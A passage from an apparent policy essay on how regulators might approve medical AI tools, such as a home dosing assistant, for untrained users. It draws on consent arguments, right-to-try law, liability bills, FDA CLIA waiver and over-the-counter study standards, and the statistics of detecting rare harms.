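Some medical tools are meant for people without the relevant specialty. In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which screens diabetic patients for eye damage in a primary care office. The doctor gets one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the image. A medical degree gives the doctor little insight into the tool's errors. The reason to trust it is a 900-person trial, which a well-informed patient could also read about.

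Professionals may have no more freedom to refuse than patients do, because employers often choose the software. Even professionals who choose a model freely, with full knowledge of its faults, are mostly accepting a risk to someone else. The lawyer who used ChatGPT risked his client's case as well as his own reputation.

### Why adults' choices should still count

Defenders of consent can object that these standards are too high. A competent adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, and patients agree to general anaesthesia although scientists do not fully understand how it works. They need to know only roughly how likely it is to go wrong, how bad that would be and what the alternatives are. If ordinary people can decide about anaesthesia on that basis, it seems condescending to say they cannot decide about a chatbot.

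Withholding AI tools from the public also does harm, mostly to people who have no professional to ask. In the invented dosing example, 1.6% of the assistant's answers contained errors that a layperson didn't catch. If a carer who has to guess gets 5% of doses wrong, withholding the assistant roughly triples the errors. In that case, the carer's father is safer with the assistant, even though it would fail a hospital's standard.

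I find no good reply to this where the tool really does beat the alternative, but that has to be measured.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

Utah is gathering evidence by letting companies test, under supervision, AI that renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. One of them, Legion Health, refills certain psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and its system stops or passes the case on if a safety check flags a problem. A bill in Illinois would exempt AI therapy in approved research programmes from the state's restrictions, as long as participants gave informed consent and could reach a licensed professional. Both approaches give people some access before the evidence is complete, but neither treats clicking "I agree"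 as sufficient protection.

### Expanded access and the right to try

Drug law has dealt with a similar demand for decades. US patients can get unapproved drugs outside a clinical trial mainly through the FDA's expanded access program or under the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets patients and doctors bypass the agency.

| | Expanded access | Right to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's condition | Serious or immediately life-threatening, with no satisfactory alternative | Life-threatening, with approved treatments exhausted and no way to join a trial of the drug |
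| Evidence about the drug | Enough for the FDA to find that the potential benefit justifies the risk | A completed phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing, and continuing development |
| Doctor's role for a single patient | Judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, apply to the FDA, obtain ethics review and consent, and report the results | Certify that the patient qualifies, without payment from the manufacturer for doing so, and obtain written consent |
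| FDA permission | Required | Not required |

The FDA grants about 99% of expanded access requests, so its review rarely stops a patient, though the need to apply may deter some doctors. Under either route the manufacturer can refuse to supply the drug. In 2007 a federal appeals court held in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs.

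Under both routes, consent can reduce the evidence required, but only for people whose alternatives are very poor. Even the Right to Try Act requires some testing in humans and a doctor with no direct payment at stake. A general chatbot gives medical advice to anyone, including people who could easily see a doctor, and nobody checks whether they have a better option.

The drug rules would not work unchanged for AI, because the people with the best claim to a less reliable tool often have no doctor to certify them. A regulator could instead ask the developer to show that the tool works better than what these people would otherwise do, and to provide a nurse by phone for urgent cases. A patient with twenty years' experience of kidney disease could then choose the home dosing assistant on much the same grounds as a dying patient chooses an experimental drug.

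### Risks to other people

A patient's consent covers only harm to the patient, not to a cyclist they hit while sedated. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Terms of service could not have settled whether those harmed had consented, because the companies an agent breaks into may never have opened an account.

Some state bills would address these limits through liability. Manatt Health describes a New York bill that would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who do not use the model, so the injured person would not have to prove the developer was careless. The bill applies if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model could have anticipated it. An Illinois bill would protect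 users by stopping chatbot companies from disclaiming liability for some kinds of harmful information. A California bill would prevent a developer from arguing that it is not responsible for a harm because a licensed professional failed to override the AI.

No state had passed an AI liability bill of this kind when Manatt Health published its overview in spring 2026. Under the New York bill, the cyclist might have a claim against the developer of the dosing assistant, but only if the patient could not have foreseen the overdose. If the patient knew the assistant's faults well enough to give informed consent, the cyclist might have no claim, because the patient could have foreseen the overdose.

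## How to test a system that untrained people will use

A developer has to watch ordinary people use a home dosing assistant to find out whether it is safer than guesswork. The FDA already asks for such studies before clinics without qualified laboratory staff can run a diagnostic test, and before a drug moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale. In both cases, it has a separate standard of evidence for untrained users.

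### The waiver for simple diagnostic tests

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), US laboratories need a certificate to test samples from the human body. A doctor's office without qualified laboratory staff can get a certificate of waiver, but it may run only tests that the FDA has waived. The FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Decision Summaries* explains that tests cleared for home or over-the-counter use are waived automatically. The makers of most other tests have to apply for a waiver.

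An applicant for a CLIA waiver must show that its test is simple and has an insignificant risk of an erroneous result. FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) describes a simple test as one that uses an untreated sample, such as urine or blood from a fingertip, and needs no centrifuge, calibration or calculation. The result should be easy to read, and the instructions should suit a reader aged about 12.

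The waiver sets stricter requirements for both safety and evidence. According to the FDA, the risk of an erroneous result should generally be "far less for waived tests than non-waived tests". Most diagnostic tests reach the market through clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020) notes that trained operators often run the studies for clearance, but recommends that untrained operators run those for a waiver.

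This is nearly the opposite of the exemption for clinicians' software, which doesn't require developers to measure how well users catch errors. In the waiver guidance, the FDA also says it does not recommend training as the only protection against a source of harm.

### Misusing the kit on purpose

The maker begins with a hazard analysis, a list of everything that could produce a wrong result. An operator might use the wrong sample or an expired cartridge, drop the device, or be unable to tell two coloured lines apart.

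The maker next runs flex studies, deliberately misusing the kit to find out when it fails. Tobin (2020), in *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1998 (CLIA) Waiver Applications Final Guidances*, gives the example of a test whose instructions call for three drops of sample. The maker tries one, two, three, four, five and six drops, and finds that the test fails with one or six. The maker then has to show that the device stops or warns the operator when the number of drops is outside the safe range.

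The FDA prefers a fail-safe, which prevents a wrong result from appearing. One example is an analyser that won't read an expired cartridge. If a fail-safe isn't feasible, the maker should add a failure alert, which warns the operator that something has gone wrong.

### A fentanyl test for doctors' offices

In May 2026 the FDA waived a urine test for the opioid fentanyl made by Healgen Scientific. The operator drips urine into a cassette, waits five minutes, puts the cassette into an analyser and reads "Negative" or "Positive".

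FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary* for this test (CW250016) describes about 20 flex studies. Healgen dropped the equipment from one metre, ran the analyser upside down, placed it beside a spinning centrifuge, and applied between 33 and 200 microlitres of urine instead of the intended 80. The analyser either gave the right result or displayed "INVALID STRIP". It also rejects cassettes that are expired, already used or inserted backwards.

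The analyser was accurate when operators inserted the cassette between 5 and 14 minutes after adding the urine. The instructions set a limit of 10 minutes, which leaves a four-minute margin. The summary lists no error message for a cassette inserted too late, so the patient seems to depend on the operator to keep track of the time.

For the accuracy study, Healgen recruited nine operators at three doctors' offices. Eight were medical assistants and one was a nurse, and none had training in the test. They received only the quick reference instructions and the user manual. The FDA concluded that the application supported a waiver.

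The same test had gone through ordinary clearance in August 2025. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, reports that in the clearance study, three operators at three doctors' offices each tested 80 urine samples. Each office got five samples wrong. All 15 errors were on samples with fentanyl concentrations within 50% of the cutoff between a negative and a positive result. Nearly half the samples were in that range, so the error rate of about 6% is probably higher than an ordinary clinic would see.

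"Untrained" here means untrained in laboratory work. Most people at home don't handle samples every week or have a doctor nearby, as a medical assistant does, so home tests need studies with laypeople. Innolitics' *AllSource Drug Detector FenTest; AllSource Drug Detector Fentanyl Test* describes such a study for a different fentanyl test.

| Route to market | Who ran the fentanyl test in the study | Setting |
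| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance | 3 operators, training not stated | 3 doctors' offices |
| Waiver | 8 medical assistants and 1 nurse, with only the instructions | 3 doctors' offices |
| Home use (a different product) | 140 laypeople | Lay user study |

The laypeople correctly read 75% of the samples that were 25% below the cutoff, and all of the others. Like the clearance operators, they made their errors on samples close to the cutoff. A user study with only easy cases would not have revealed these errors.

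### Comparing untrained and trained operators

FebriDx, a fingertip blood test that helps clinicians tell bacterial from non-bacterial infections, received its waiver in March 2026. FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary* for FebriDx reports a study at nine clinics in which 16 untrained and 16 trained operators tested the same patients in separate spaces, without seeing each other's results.

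| | Trained operator: bacterial | Trained operator: non-bacterial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained operator: bacterial | 106 | 8 |
| Untrained operator: non-bacterial | 1 | 480 |

The two operators disagreed on 9 of 595 pairs, or 1.5%. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, because if FebriDx were wrong about a patient, both operators would probably report the same wrong answer. The FDA relied on an earlier study with trained users for evidence that the test works.

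FebriDx's failure alerts worked well. The device displays a control line when the test has run properly. In 26 tests the result was invalid, and each time the operator noticed and repeated the test. All 26 repeats were valid. But in the flex studies, the test detected none of 15 weakly positive samples when operators only half-filled the blood tube. The maker relies on the device's design and clear instructions to prevent underfilling.

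FebriDx also shows why makers should test the instructions as well as the device. In an earlier study, untrained users got 11 of 90 results wrong for one type of sample, and two people accounted for most of those errors. After the maker simplified the instructions, six new users read 15 mock results each and got all 90 right.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 90 readings came from only six people and are not independent. Suppose one person in ten consistently misreads the result. A group of six would still have a 53% chance (0.9<sup>6</sup>) of including no such person and so getting a perfect score. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating thousands of conversations with a few dozen volunteers as independent trials.

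### From prescription to over-the-counter sale

US law requires a prescription for a drug that is not safe to use without a practitioner's supervision. A company that wants to sell such a drug over the counter has to show that buyers can use it safely without a doctor, and it may need up to three kinds of study. A label comprehension study tests whether people, including those who read poorly, understand the packaging. A self-selection study asks people whether the drug is right for them personally and compares their answers with a clinician's. In an actual-use study, people buy the drug and take it at home.

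Self-selection has no real equivalent in the diagnostic waiver, but it matters a great deal for AI. A buyer with liver disease may understand every word of a warning and still not realize that it applies to them. Similarly, someone with failing kidneys has to recognize that an AI dosing assistant wasn't built for them.

A weakness of actual-use studies is that people misreport what they did. In the main study for Opill, a contraceptive pill that the FDA approved for over-the-counter sale in 2023, roughly 30% of participants reported taking more pills than they had received. An AI developer would have an advantage, since its logs record what people asked and what the system answered, though not what people did afterward.

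Some drugs are too complicated to explain on a label alone. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a final rule, lets a company sell such a drug without a prescription if buyers first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire that checks whether the drug suits them. The company must report failures of this step to FDA. It can also sell a prescription version at the same time, with the extra step as the only meaningful difference.

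The rule could be a precedent for selling a dosing assistant in two versions. Home users would first have to answer questions about kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines, while pharmacists would get a version without the questionnaire. But people can lie, or try again with different answers after being refused access.

The rule has not yet been tested in practice. The FDA postponed its start in January 2025, and the agency's page for consumers, *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), still listed no approved drug of this kind in July 2026. The first may be a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* reports that consumers in a study completed in 2024 used an online application to judge accurately whether the statin suited them. Before the FDA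 could approve nonprescription sale, the company would have to show that an ordinary label does not work. A regulator could similarly require chatbot developers to test whether a disclaimer is enough before relying on one.

### A user study for the dosing assistant

Most of the waiver's steps carry over to a tool with one narrow purpose.

| Step | Diagnostic test | Home dosing assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
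| Make it simple | Untreated sample, plain result | One dose for one prescription, in plain language |
| List the hazards | Wrong sample, expired cartridge | Weight in pounds entered as kilograms, a medicine left out |
| Misuse it on purpose | Too many drops | Misspelt drug names, contradictory answers |
| Add a fail-safe | No result from a used cassette | No dose if the kidney results are a year old |
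| Add a failure alert | "INVALID STRIP" | A warning when a second AI system disagrees |
| Test it with untrained people | Medical assistants in a busy clinic | Carers and patients at home, with only the instructions |

The failure alert is the hardest feature to copy in an AI system. A urine test strip shows no control line if it has too little urine on it, but a wrong dose from an AI looks exactly like a right one. The traffic-light signal that Qazi and colleagues showed to doctors is probably the closest equivalent to a control line, though it can miss errors that several models share.

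The study needs realistic participants. The FDA encourages makers to recruit the least trained operators they expect and to run the study during normal work, while people are also doing other tasks. Nobody may coach the participants, though they can call a helpline if real customers will have one. For the assistant, that means recruiting tired carers and people who read poorly, and letting them use their own phones. They could work through written cases and count out dummy tablets, so that nobody takes a wrong dose.

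Researchers would plant errors in some of the tool's answers and count how many people noticed. They should also record how often people rejected correct doses and how often the final dose was wrong. A group of pharmacists would do the same cases. A third group would use whatever they normally use at home instead of the tool, since a tool can do worse than a pharmacist and still be better than what people use now.

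Suppose that in a hypothetical study, 300 laypeople and 60 pharmacists each review 20 cases, one of which contains a planted overdose. If 40% of the laypeople and 60% of the pharmacists catch it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The study would show that pharmacists catch more overdoses, but not whether the gap is small or large. If those rates are accurate, laypeople miss 60% of overdoses and pharmacists miss 40%, so the home version's error rate must be two thirds of the hospital version's to give the same risk per answer.

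Researchers have already tried most parts of this design, though in separate trials. Bean and colleagues used laypeople, realistic tasks and a control group, but planted no errors. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a trial that included only doctors. Developers worried about misuse also study people using models, as Anthropic did with its teams of biologists. It would be reasonable to expect developers to put the same effort into studying accidents.

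### Simulated users

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to replace the human participants with a second language model that simulates patients and can hold thousands of conversations overnight.

The evidence so far suggests that simulated users perform too well to stand in for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, while the real people did so about a third of the time. A likely reason is that a model playing a patient reports the symptoms in an orderly way, while real people leave things out.

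Simulated users may improve if they are trained on real conversations. In *ChatBench* (2025), Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman turned test questions into conversations between people and AI. The AI's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be with its help. A simulated user predicted this better after the researchers trained it on some of the real conversations. But a developer would still need real conversations to train and check the simulated user, especially for a new kind of user or task.

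Simulated users are better suited to flex studies than to the accuracy study. They can try thousands of strange inputs to find where an assistant fails, and the developer can fix any dangerous answer they uncover, whether or not real people would behave that way. But a simulated patient's success is much weaker evidence that a real patient would be safe.

### Open-ended use and frequent updates

No study can cover every question people might ask a general chatbot, whereas the fentanyl test is used for one question and can show only two results or an error message. A chatbot's developer could test the most common and most dangerous uses, chosen from real conversations, and a regulator could allow the developer to advertise only the tested uses. People would still ask about other things, such as chest pain in a recipe app. The app could refuse to answer or refer them to a doctor, and a user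 study could test whether they then saw one.

New versions of models also come out faster than studies can finish. The FebriDx user study ran from December 2024 to July 2025, and the waiver took effect in March 2026, about 15 months after the study began. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. If a study of the same length had begun when Fable 5 was released, it would have ended after version 5.2 came out.

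If a maker modifies a waived test but leaves the quick instructions nearly unchanged, the FDA may accept flex and usability studies instead of another full comparison of trained and untrained operators. An AI developer could likewise repeat its automated tests for every update and run the large user study only when an update changes how people use the system.

This would work only if people catch the new version's errors about as often as the old one's. They might not, because a model that writes more persuasively could make the same wrong dose harder to spot. A small study with planted errors could check this in a few weeks. In the meantime, the developer could keep the tested version available so that hospitals and carers don't have to switch immediately.

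### Harms too rare for a study to find

A study of a few hundred people can measure how often they catch planted errors, but it says little about severe harms that happen once in 10,000 uses. The rule of three shows why. If each use has a probability *p* of causing severe harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

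(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Uses with no severe harm | Highest plausible rate | Possible severe harms per million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

None of the 1,216 FebriDx tests was still invalid after a repeat, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.25% for the rate of such results. The FDA reports 0.3% because it used a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

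A laboratory test that fails once in 1,000 times may be acceptable if a doctor confirms the result. For a chatbot with millions of users, the same rate of severe harm would be a disaster. A trial with 300 volunteers could not rule out even a rate of 1 in 100, even if none of them were severely harmed.

A developer can estimate rare harms with fewer user-study trials by measuring the parts of the expected-harm formula separately. Suppose it runs the dosing assistant alone on 300,000 realistic questions and finds 30 dangerous doses, or 1 in 10,000. In the user study, laypeople miss 60% of planted dangerous doses. The expected rate of uncaught dangerous doses is then 0.0001 × 0.60, or 60 per million uses. A user study without planted errors would need about 17,000 uses, on average, to observe one case.

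This estimate depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. It also assumes that people are as alert at home as in a study where one case in 20 is wrong. They probably aren't, since rare errors are harder to notice. Someone has to recognize the 30 dangerous doses among 300,000 answers, presumably with another AI system that may miss the same errors the assistant makes. The true rate could easily be several times higher than 60 per million, so the developer would need to keep counting harms after release, as drug companies must do when an extra condition for nonprescription use fails.
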